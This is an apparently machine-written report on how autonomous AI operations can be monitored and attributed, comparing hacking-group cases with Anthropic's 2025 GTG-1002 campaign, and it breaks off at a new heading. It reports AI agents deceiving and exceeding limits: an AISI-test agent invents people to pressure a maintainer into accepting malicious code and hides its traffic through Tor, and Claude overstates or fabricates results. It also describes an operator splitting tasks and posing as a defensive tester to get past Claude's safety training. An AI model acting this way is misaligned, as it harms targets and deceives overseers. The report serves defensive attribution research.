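# Which layer of an autonomous AI operation is most durable for monitoring and attribution

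## The layers of an autonomous AI operation

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages, send messages, read the results and continue from them. An autonomous AI operation is a set of actions by one or more such agents toward a single goal, together with everything the agents run on and work through. Some operations are intrusions that a person ordered, while others begin as ordinary work and end with results nobody intended. In both cases, the damage alone may not identify the operator (the person or organisation that deployed the agents), so investigators have to work from traces.

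Those traces collect in six places, or layers:

- Compute: the chips on which the model runs, and the data centres that hold them.
- Infrastructure: the servers, domain names, network addresses and hijacked machines through which the operation acts.
- Accounts: the registrations under which the operator buys or borrows access to services.
- Model: the trained network, with the text that goes into it and comes out.
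- Orchestration: the software around the model. A harness gives one model its tools and instructions and runs its control loop; further software may divide work among several agents and store their progress.
- Behaviour on the target: what the agents do once they reach somebody else's machine.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes the agent itself in similar terms, as hardware, model and orchestration, memory, and tools. Accounts and the target are outside the agent, but they matter just as much for finding its operator.

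### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a man wants to steal a freight company's customer database. He opens an account with a model provider, which runs a model on its own or rented machines and sells access to it. He opens another with a cloud host and rents a small server. Both firms now have his email address, his payment method and the network addresses he signed in from. These records are traces in the accounts layer, and the freight company cannot see them.

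The operator installs a harness on the rented server and instructs it to get into the freight company's network and copy the customer table. The harness breaks this into tasks and writes notes to disk as it works. The instruction, the task list and the notes are orchestration traces, and the operator can read all of them. The cloud host owns the disk and could preserve a copy if a court ordered it, though it has no routine reason to look. The model provider sees only what the harness includes in a request.

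The harness then sends its first request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider logs the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call, and keeps the log for a limited time. This log is a detailed trace in the model layer, but it is partial because the provider cannot see the man's server, his tools or what happens to the output after it leaves. Bollinger and colleagues also note that some providers let enterprise customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs.

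While the model works on the request, it runs on chips in a data centre. The company that owns the chips can see how many chip-hours the work took, on what kind of chip, and how much power and network traffic it used. Cloud companies already collect such data for billing and fraud detection, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The data doesn't include the text of the request, but physical measurements can reveal the kind of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second traces and used them to distinguish between training a model, using a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. An observer measuring power this way would learn that the chip was answering requests, but not that the requests concerned a freight company.

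The model's reply contains a command that probes the company's remote-login page. The harness sends it through two hijacked home routers, so the company's log shows the second router's address and nothing further back. This route is the infrastructure layer, and several parties each see part of it. The cloud host sees traffic leaving for the first router, the internet companies in between see their own links, and the victim sees the last hop. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a similar scenario, in which an attack on a US Defense Department computer arrives from an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas, while the intruder is in Greece.

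Some hours later a guessed password works and a command runs on the freight company's database server. The company can log this behaviour on the target, including the command, the order and pace of the commands around it, the files they touched and the mistakes made along the way. The command's output then travels back to the harness and into the next request, so some of the company's data ends up in the provider's log. Neither firm knows that the other holds the other half of the record. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The victim can observe the agent but not the account behind it, while the provider can observe the account but not what the agent does in the world.

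### Who runs the model

The man could have done without the provider, but only by running an open-weight model himself. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Visibility depends on who runs the model, because companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also sell access to open-weight models, and calls to those models pass through an account like any others. Even an operator who runs the model himself may be renting the chips. The table shows who can see each layer under the three arrangements.

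| Layer | Model bought from a provider | Open-weight model on rented chips | Open-weight model on the operator's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Provider; owner of the data centre | Cloud host | Operator |
| Model | Provider | Operator | Operator |
| Accounts | Provider; host of any rented server | Cloud host | Host of any rented server |
| Orchestration | Operator; provider in part | Operator; cloud host, if it copies the disk | Operator; host of any rented server, if it copies the disk |
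| Infrastructure | Hosts and network companies in part; victim at the last hop | The same | The same |
| Behaviour on the target | Victim | Victim | Victim |

Each cloud company's records cover only its own systems, as Ansari points out, and exclude hardware that an operator owns. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a fully local agent leaves close to zero outwardly visible traces. This estimate applies to the machine the agent runs on, and when the agent breaks into someone else's machine, the victim can still log as much as before.

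Many agents fall between these arrangements, with the harness on the operator's computer and the model at a provider. Every step of reasoning then produces an outgoing connection to a known provider address. A network company can see that connection but can't read what passes through it. An operator can also divide the work among providers, which would leave each with requests that look harmless by themselves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting offensive agents, expect this to become more common.

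Running a frontier-capable system privately requires at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to a cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed. That is a large purchase for one person but a small one for a state or a criminal group with income.

### Monitoring and attribution

Monitoring means noticing that an operation is under way, and attribution means establishing what was behind it. A party can detect an operation without being able to attribute it. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that floods another company's service with requests. The company notices at once, has the traffic in its logs and can block it, but nothing in those logs leads to the account that deployed the agent.

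Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that a detection system should answer. Four are about monitoring: whether an agent or a person is acting, whether the agent is within its authorised limits, whether its behaviour is malicious, and whether the incident belongs to a wider campaign. Another is how the attack works, including which models and components it uses. Only the last is about who is responsible and under whose authority the agent acts.

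Attribution can identify software (a particular model in a particular harness), an account (a particular customer of a provider), or a person or organisation. For human hackers, Lin similarly distinguished the machine, the person at the keys and the party ultimately responsible, and argued that identifying one does not automatically identify the next. His scheme needs some adjustment for agents because nobody has to be at the keys while an agent works, and the software now makes choices that used to reveal a human intruder's habits.

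Defenders who know the software know what to look for and possibly which provider to call. If the account is known, a provider can warn the customer, cut off access, preserve evidence and respond to a court order. Punishment requires identifying a person or an organisation. The step from account to person is easy to get wrong because, as Lin notes, an intruder may be using stolen credentials. If the man in the freight case had bought a stolen access key, the provider's log would have identified the correct account, but that account would have belonged to a stranger.

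Investigators also need not find the answers in order. Lin writes that in 2013 the security company Mandiant tied years of espionage to a particular unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, but was unsure of the real names of the individuals involved. The final answer also depends partly on law and politics. Lin's intruder in Greece is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the group's head dines with a Russian intelligence officer. More forensic work on the computers would not settle which of these parties to blame.

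### Misuse and rogue deployment

The freight case is deliberate misuse because a man wanted the database and the agents served his purpose. It would be a rogue deployment if he ran a security firm and had told the agents to test his own network, and they had gone on to the freight company by themselves. In a rogue deployment, agents act outside the limits set by the organisation that runs them, and no person directs the harmful acts. The freight company's logs could look identical in both cases.

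An operator who did not want the intrusion behaves differently from one who did. He has probably signed up under his real name, keeps his orchestration logs and will hand them over if asked. He may also not know that the intrusion happened. Lin remarks that traditional attribution covers foul play and not accidents. Rogue deployments are hard to place in either category because they can look like foul play to the victim even though the operator meant no harm.

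An AI agent may hide its activity even when its operator has nothing to hide, as happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI could read the whole transcript, but the maintainer had only the invented people to judge by. The agent also sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. This set off an alert in AISI's general network monitoring, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the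 model providers' misuse filters, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes 2026 as the year of the first real-world, though bounded, losses of control over AI systems, and traces them all to AI companies' internal use of their own agents. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. The pattern also includes AISI, which is not a company, so it extends at least slightly beyond AI companies. If agents one day copy themselves and outlive their task, authority will be harder to establish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for deploying agents across organisations, treats the actions of such copies as still attributable to the organisation that first deployed the agents, even though nobody there oversees them any longer.

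### Durability and specificity

An indicator is a trace that investigators can use to recognise an operation or link it to another. Its value depends on two properties. The first is durability, which is how much time, money and skill an operator must spend to make the indicator stop working. The hash of a malicious file, a short code computed from its contents, has almost no durability because any small change to the file produces a new hash. Durability also depends on the operator. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) notes that some attackers are more able or more inclined to change than others, so the same type of indicator may last for months against one group and fail immediately against another.

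Specificity is how few operators share the indicator, and so how far it narrows the search. It has a natural unit. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains it for people: a fact that holds for a random person with probability $p$ supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits of information about who someone is. A birthday gives about 8.5 bits, and singling out one person from the whole world takes about 33. For operations, if $n$ of $N$ possible operators share an indicator, it gives

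$$\log_2(N/n) \text{ bits.}$$

Each bit of information halves the number of possible operators. If there are 1,000 to start with, a trace shared by 250 of them gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and a trace unique to one gives $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

Bits from different traces can be added only when the traces are independent. EFF's example is that a person's star sign adds no information to their birthday. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 operators use a certain model and 100 use a certain harness. If the choices are unrelated, about 25 operators use both, and the two traces together give 5.3 bits. If the harness works only with that model, all 100 of its users are among the 250, so the two traces together give 3.3 bits, the same as the harness alone.

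The formula does not include durability, and an indicator can be durable without being precise. An agent that depends on a leading commercial model must keep contacting one of a few providers unless its operator changes models. But Bollinger and colleagues found that the volume of this traffic is not a reliable signal, because so many developers contact the same providers. A file hash is precise but easy to change. Paine and colleagues see this trade-off between precision and durability throughout the conventional ranking of indicators, though they say its exact nature still needs research.

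The formula requires a count of possible operators, which nobody has, and it assumes that all of them are equally likely beforehand and that the trace is genuine. A false flag, a trace that someone plants or imitates to make an operation look like another party's work, can supply ten bits toward the wrong operator. Even when a trace is unique, investigators need something to match it against. Lin makes this point about fingerprints and typing rhythms: without a database that connects the pattern to a name, investigators can tell that the same person carried out two intrusions and still not know who it was.

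## What hacking groups have found costly to change

The best-known ranking of the traces human hackers leave is *The Pyramid of Pain*, a blog post by the security analyst David Bianco (2013). It sorts these traces, or indicators, by how much trouble an attacker faces once defenders can recognise and block them. Indicators that are easy to replace form the wide base of the pyramid, and those that are hardest to replace form its tip.

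### The Pyramid of Pain

The table runs from the base to the tip.

| Level | What defenders recognise | What the attacker must do to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The exact contents of a file | Change one bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The network address of a server or relay | Switch to another address |
| Domain names | The name under which malware finds its server | Register, pay for and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to become visible across the internet |
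| Network and host artefacts | Distinctive marks that a tool leaves in traffic or on a machine | Work out which mark gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
| Tools | A program, even after moderate changes | Find or write another program for the same job and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | A way of working, whichever program carries it out | Learn a different way of working |

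Attackers barely notice when defenders block something at the lowest levels. Someone who connects through Tor may change addresses all day without caring. Artefacts are the first level at which blocking makes more work for a person. Bianco's example is a scanning tool that identifies itself to websites with a string containing a misplaced space or semicolon. If defenders block every request carrying that string, the attacker has to spend time finding out what they noticed, although fixing it may be trivial.

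Defenders reach the tools level when they can detect a program in so many ways that its owner gives up on it. The owner must then research and develop a replacement and train to use it. At the top level, defenders watch for the technique itself, such as Pass-the-Hash, in which an intruder logs in with the stored, scrambled form of a password without learning the password. Defenders can spot this in Windows logs no matter which program the intruder used. An attacker who loses several techniques at once must either give up or start again, and Bianco thought giving up would look attractive.

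*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a detection method that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built on Bianco's ranking. But Bianco argued from experience and did not measure how much time or money any replacement took. He was also thinking about blocking attacks, not attributing them. In this report's terms, the pyramid ranks durability but not specificity. For example, spear-phishing, or sending deceptive emails to chosen employees, is a technique and so belongs at the tip, but it hardly narrows the search because so many groups do it.

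### From a trace to a person

To identify an attacker, investigators need a way to get from one trace to the next. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes each step of an intrusion as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four are the corners of a diamond, and the lines between them show where knowing one can lead to another. Suppose a company finds malware on a server. The malware is a capability, and the domain it contacts is infrastructure. The domain's registration record may lead to the adversary, and a list of other machines that contacted the domain may lead to more victims. Analysts call each of these moves a pivot.

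The adversary corner is usually empty when an investigation starts. The basic diamond has no line from victim to adversary, so investigators have to identify the adversary through the tools or the infrastructure. An extended version adds the adversary's social and political reasons for picking the victim, which can suggest suspects. Caltagirone and colleagues also separate the hacker who carries out the intrusion from the customer who benefits, and infrastructure the adversary owns from infrastructure that belongs to others, such as the hijacked routers in the freight case. They attach a confidence value to every entry but let each user of the model decide how to calculate it.

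*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a judgement people build up on three levels, and that no calculation could settle it. Technical investigators ask how the intruder got in, operational analysts ask what kind of campaign the intrusion belongs to, and senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each higher level, because investigators can use a log file to work out how an intruder got in but can rarely find a motive in it.

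Having more kinds of evidence helps most at the top layer. In 1998 investigators discovered a long series of intrusions, later called Moonlight Maze, into the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They began with forensic data, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, intelligence from outside the intrusions let the investigators attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

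Rid and Buchanan consider some popular clues weak. Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, although investigators use both to support conclusions they have reached on other grounds. Shared code is stronger evidence when the code is rare. Researchers were fairly sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. But a single supplier may equip several groups with the same software. In the cases Rid and Buchanan examined, the most convincing public evidence generally came from an attacker's mistake or failure to think about forensics.

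### APT1 after its exposure

The case of APT1, the Chinese espionage group in Lin's 2013 example, prompted Bianco's post. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) identified the army unit behind the group as Unit 61398 and counted break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including domain names, file hashes, 13 encryption certificates and descriptions of over 40 families of malware. Bianco complained that defenders were focusing on the list of domains and neglecting the material on how the malware behaved.

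Mandiant based its attribution on both bulk connection data and personal details. Over two years, it recorded the intruders logging in to their own attack servers 1,905 times. The keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97% of those sessions, and 817 of the 832 IP addresses used to log in were in China. The intruders also used a relay tool, and 613 of the 614 addresses behind it belonged to four network blocks in Shanghai.

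A nickname that someone has used for years is harder to erase than a keyboard setting is to change. In January 2004 a man calling himself UglyGorilla asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October he used the same email address to register hugesoft.org, the earliest APT1 domain Mandiant knew of. In 2007 he signed a piece of malware with his nickname. The user list of the forum rootkit.com, which hackers leaked in 2011, contained the same email address and a Shanghai network address from the group's home range. On a site for Chinese developers, the account "uglygorilla" listed its owner's real name as Wang Dong.

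Mandiant linked these people to Unit 61398 because the group's location, mission and apparent size all matched what public sources showed about the unit. It used no classified intelligence. Mandiant conceded that another well-funded organisation might be doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, but thought this unlikely. In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted Wang Dong and four other officers of the unit. Rid and Buchanan point out that the indictment gave less forensic detail than Mandiant had published.

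The exposure is a fair test of the pyramid because Mandiant published indicators from several levels on one day, 18 February 2013. Rid and Buchanan report that the activity Mandiant described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly day 160. Mandiant found that APT1 abandoned most of the published infrastructure and shifted towards new tools, according to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*. Mandiant saw no significant change in the other Chinese groups it tracked, more than 20 in all, which suggests that publication caused the shift. APT12, another Chinese group whose activities had become public that January, reacted much as APT1 did and took about 150 days to recover, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014).

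Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report* recounts that a Mandiant executive told US senators the hackers were also altering the public records researchers had used to identify them. The changes came too late to hide the evidence of who they were, since Mandiant had already published the old registration details.

Techniques changed much less, and so did targets, since new servers would not change what information the group's customers wanted. In late April, the security company Cyber Squared found "little change" in how the group worked, SecurityWeek reported. This is weak evidence about a whole organisation because it came from one malicious ZIP file with a decoy invitation to a defence conference, according to *After lull, PLA 'Comment Crew' hasn't changed cyber-espionage tactics* (2013). Mandiant's later observation is stronger evidence. After a few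 quiet months, the group went back to many of the organisations it had already stolen from, as Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* describes.

So far this fits Bianco's order, in which infrastructure changes first and habits last. The domains fit it less well. In March 2014 ThreatConnect, formerly Cyber Squared, found a server with malware disguised as documents about the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. ThreatConnect's *Old Habits Die Hard* traced the server to two domains, gmailboxes.com and marsbrother.com, that researchers had publicly linked to APT1 since 2011. Mandiant's report had also included gmailboxes.com. The malware was a variant of a known APT1 program and unpacked part of itself with an algorithm that Mandiant had documented a year earlier.

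Replacing a domain costs a few dollars and takes a day or two, yet these two were still in use after three years of publicity. ThreatConnect blamed defenders' short memories. If few organisations block an old domain, its owner has little reason to drop it. An indicator's age alone is therefore poor evidence that it is durable in the sense of being hard to change.

Other groups responded to exposure in different ways. According to Rid and Buchanan, the Spanish-speaking operation Careto shut down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it in 2014, while another, NetTraveler, moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on. Chinese groups have also become more careful. SecurityBrief UK quoted Sandra Joyce of Google as saying that they now replace their infrastructure every 30 days and use commodity malware. Indicators based on that infrastructure therefore expire sooner, and the malware is less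 specific to any one group.

A group's code can also be reused by others. In 2018 McAfee found code from an APT1 backdoor in attacks on targets in South Korea, the United States and Canada. ThreatDown's *The Advanced Persistent Threat Files* concludes that another group was probably reusing it, because the attackers' techniques differed from APT1's. If so, an analyst who relied on code resemblance alone would have blamed the wrong group, even if the reuse wasn't meant to deceive.

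### Olympic Destroyer and a forged resemblance

In February 2018, malware deliberately built to mislead investigators about its origin disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website and kept some visitors from printing their tickets. Researchers at Cisco named it Olympic Destroyer. Its file-wiping component resembled one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and it checked for a file whose name recalled the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which investigators had linked to Lazarus. Other analysts saw overlaps with Chinese groups.

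The most precise clue was the wiper's Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's development tools record the versions used to build a program. Kaspersky found that the header exactly matched one from a Lazarus program and matched no other file in its collection, harmless or malicious.

Kaspersky's researchers then checked the header against the program itself. The header listed development tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained an error message from a version released about a decade later. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file, which was easy for anyone who knew that analysts compared such headers. The forgery failed because the header did not match the rest of the program, a mistake that a more careful forger could have avoided.

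The public trail to Russia began instead with the booby-trapped Word documents that the hackers had emailed to people connected with the Games. As Andy Greenberg recounted in *Wired* in 2019, Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye linked them to similar documents aimed at Ukrainian targets and followed the servers behind them. One connection led to a domain that the FBI had listed in an alert about the 2016 intrusions into election systems in Arizona and Illinois. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged Anatoliy Kovalev, an officer in Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with hacking a state election board.

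In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged Kovalev and five other officers of the unit over a string of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, and accused them of imitating Lazarus code to shift the blame. According to the indictment, two of the officers wrote parts of the malware and others prepared the deceptive emails. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments for their help, but the indictment doesn't show how investigators learned who had written which part. The reused infrastructure supports the link to the unit, but identifying the individual officers depends largely on evidence that the public has not seen.

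The forgers put some effort into the features that malware analysts compare, and much less into the servers and domains behind the emails, even though domains are easier to replace than tools on Bianco's ranking. A new domain protects only the next operation, because old records still connect the earlier ones.

### Turla and a borrowed Iranian network

An intruder can leave a false trail without forging anything by using another group's real tools. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency published a joint advisory on Turla, a group widely associated with Russia. Turla had been using Neuron and Nautilus, two implants (programs that keep a hacker's access to a machine open). The British agency had described both in 2017 as tools that Turla used, but in the advisory the two agencies concluded that the implants were Iranian in origin and that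 the Iranians behind them almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

Turla had broken into the Iranian group's infrastructure. It stole lists of files and keylogger output that recorded the Iranian hackers at work, and it used their control servers to place its own malware on machines they had already compromised. A victim who correctly traced the malware's traffic to one of those servers would still have attributed the attack to the wrong country, because Iranians had set up the server.

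The two agencies told the groups apart by the order of events across many victims. On some machines, an implant arrived from an address associated with the Iranian group, and infrastructure associated with Turla later connected to it. Turla must have had the Iranians' encryption keys to give the implant orders. It also scanned for an Iranian backdoor in at least 35 countries, which whoever installed the backdoor would have had little reason to do. A single victim's logs would not have shown any of this. The advisory does not explain how the agencies knew what had happened inside the Iranian network, which few private investigators could have seen.

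### Reuse, imitation and corroboration

In each case hackers reused something because it saved work. Rid and Buchanan say groups keep the same servers and software from one break-in to the next because it is efficient, and efficiency probably also explains why a man would use one nickname for years. Hackers could have changed these traces without much technical difficulty, but doing so would have taken continuous attention from everyone involved, even on days when nobody seemed to be watching.

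Publicity makes such traces less useful in two ways. Mandiant warned that publishing the group's indicators would shorten their useful life, because it expected the group to drop them. Other people can also copy published indicators. The forger of the Olympic Destroyer header needed a Lazarus sample and some idea of what analysts looked for, and both were available in 2018. A well-known indicator therefore becomes less specific even if its original owner never changes it. Secrecy isn't always better, though, since Rid and Buchanan also found that publishing details lets outsiders improve an attribution and helps other organisations defend themselves.

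Behaviour is harder to copy in full than a header, but published reports describe behaviour too. Researchers have used one AI model to imitate five state hacking groups.

The more secure attributions combined technical traces with evidence from outside the intrusion. For APT1 that evidence was a person's accounts, and for Turla it was intelligence about another group's network. Payments and photographs can also provide it. According to the July 2018 US indictment of GRU officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party, bitcoin from one source paid for the website that published stolen emails. Bitcoin from the same source also went to an account used to renew a domain that malware on the party's network contacted. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher linked a hacker's handle to a man named Chen Ping, then used pictures from Chen's online album to place him at a Chinese army building in Shanghai.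 Rid and Buchanan found that evidence convincing, though they note that security companies disagree about the value of such research into online identities.

### The price of learning something new

The upper half of the pyramid depends on the assumption that attackers need skilled labour to change how they work. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* describes techniques as "sticky and expensive for an adversary to change". Bianco was thinking of the time skilled people need to work out how defenders spotted them, write a replacement and practise with it. Groups reuse tools for efficiency for the same reason, keeping an old backdoor only while writing another would take longer than it is worth.

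An AI agent that can write working malware, test it against a detector and follow a written account of an unfamiliar technique would reduce the work of changing tools and techniques. It would not obviously change the work at the lower levels, where somebody still has to register a domain, pay for it and wait for it to become reachable across the internet. If an agent can rewrite a backdoor in an afternoon, replacing a tool takes less time than replacing a domain, and Bianco's order, which ranks tools as harder to replace, no longer holds.

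## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

An operator whose AI agent uses existing tools well may need little new malware. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking with freely available software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

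### How the campaign worked

The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, describes it running on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing programs. The operator connected it to network scanners, password crackers and similar tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to software. Most of the operator's custom code joined these parts.

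A person started each intrusion by entering a target. The operator's software split the job into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which listed the target's services and looked for weaknesses. Claude then wrote an exploit, tested whether it would work and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

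Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems, while a person approved access to the most sensitive ones. Claude also extracted databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. In one example, this extraction and sorting took two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take. Claude kept notes in text files as it worked, so the operator could resume a campaign days later. Anthropic found signs that the operator eventually passed its access to other teams.

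Splitting the work also helped the operator get past Claude's safety training. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operator claimed to be doing defensive security testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure partly on the pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and partly on the large amount of data going into the model relative to the text coming out. Someone asking for advice would have produced the opposite pattern. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers were sceptical. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one of them, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that these hackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

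The estimate also leaves out any hours that people spent building the framework or working with other software, because Anthropic had no record of them. The human share may therefore have been larger than 10 to 20%.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic saw the model layer most fully, since it could read both the requests and Claude's replies. The requests also had to include parts of the orchestration layer, such as the task descriptions, the invented personas and any notes that Claude read or wrote. This is probably how Anthropic could describe the operator's framework in detail without having the machine it ran on.

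Anthropic banned the operator's accounts as it identified them, but did not publish how many there were or any of their registration details. The compute layer did not help find the operator because the chips belonged to Anthropic or its suppliers.

Anthropic could see only part of the operator's infrastructure. The commands Claude wrote must have included the targets' addresses, and probably those of the servers that confirmed when an exploit had worked. They would not necessarily have included the relays that the traffic passed through after it left the operator's machine, so Anthropic may not have known which address the traffic appeared to come from when it reached a victim.

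Anthropic saw activity on the targets' systems only through the tools' output and Claude's own descriptions. It found these descriptions unreliable because Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Both the operator and investigators reading the same logs had to check Claude's claims. The surest check would be a victim's own records, if someone could match them to Anthropic's.

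Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. If the operator gave part of the work to another company's model, or if the teams that took over the operator's access used no AI at all, Anthropic would have no trace of that work.

### From classifier to ban

A provider's controls usually start with a classifier, a program that scores requests or replies for signs of misuse. It can block a request or flag an account for an investigator. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests as they arrive, including requests for help developing ransomware. The company also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

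A classifier that judges each request separately is poorly suited to detecting an attack split into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because its activity went on for so long, but by then the campaign was well under way. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, using Claude to help analyse the logs. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then used the findings to improve its classifiers.

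Delaying a ban may help investigators identify more accounts and victims, but the account's owner can keep hacking in the meantime.

Banning an intruder's Claude accounts also does not remove the intruder from a victim's network. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a backdoor user account on the target's system, which would have kept working after the ban. Only the victim can delete such an account, so notifying victims matters as much as the ban.

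A list of the techniques GTG-1002 used would not have distinguished it from lower-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30, but dozens of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

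They argue that orchestration set the campaign apart, because Claude chained the stages of the attack together and decided for itself what to do next. But the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it may not be typical of the operators Anthropic missed.

Orchestration did not set GTG-1002 apart from other attackers for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found the same way of operating among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. An investigator who sees this kind of orchestration today therefore learns much less about who is behind it than they would have in 2025.

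### The attribution to China and the missing indicators

The 2025 report calls GTG-1002 Chinese and state-sponsored without explaining how Anthropic reached that conclusion. It describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the targets would interest an intelligence service, but neither fact points to China in particular. Later descriptions are more cautious. MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, lists the operator as having a "likely China nexus", and Anthropic referred in September 2026 to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence.

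The campaign's scale is weak evidence that a state was involved. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the framework let the operator work at a scale usually associated with states while doing little of the work themselves. By 2026, Anthropic had concluded that an operation's sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it.

In other cases Anthropic has given more of its reasoning for attribution. People running three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs while talking to Claude. Anthropic found public sources that supported these details. In an espionage case it calls GTG-10007, it identified two of the Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. An operator could plant details like these,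 but they at least let readers judge what the attribution rests on, and the GTG-1002 report contains nothing comparable.

Security researchers also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as addresses, domains or file hashes. According to heise online, Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission and Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, organisations that Anthropic had not notified could not check whether they had been victims too. Outside analysts also could not compare GTG-1002's servers with those of known Chinese groups.

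Published indicators would have done little to block further attacks. The tools were common, so their hashes would also have matched tools used by ordinary security testers, and the operator could have replaced any server that Anthropic named. The indicators would have been more useful for finding intrusions that companies had missed. A company could have searched its September logs for an address even if the operator had abandoned it in November.

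Anthropic's report gives no reason for leaving the indicators out. It does mention sharing information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received indicators privately. The September 2026 report partly answers the criticism, because it includes attackers' network addresses and domains for several other campaigns. It also shows that a provider can sometimes obtain such evidence from its own investigation.

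One of those campaigns suggests how quickly published indicators may go out of date. Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage operator, consistent with public reporting that ties it to the group Midnight Blizzard. Its agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware and, if they were, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Other agents researched and registered domains and set up servers for phishing. The operator had automated much of the work at the tool and domain levels of Bianco's pyramid.

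### Whether banned operators come back

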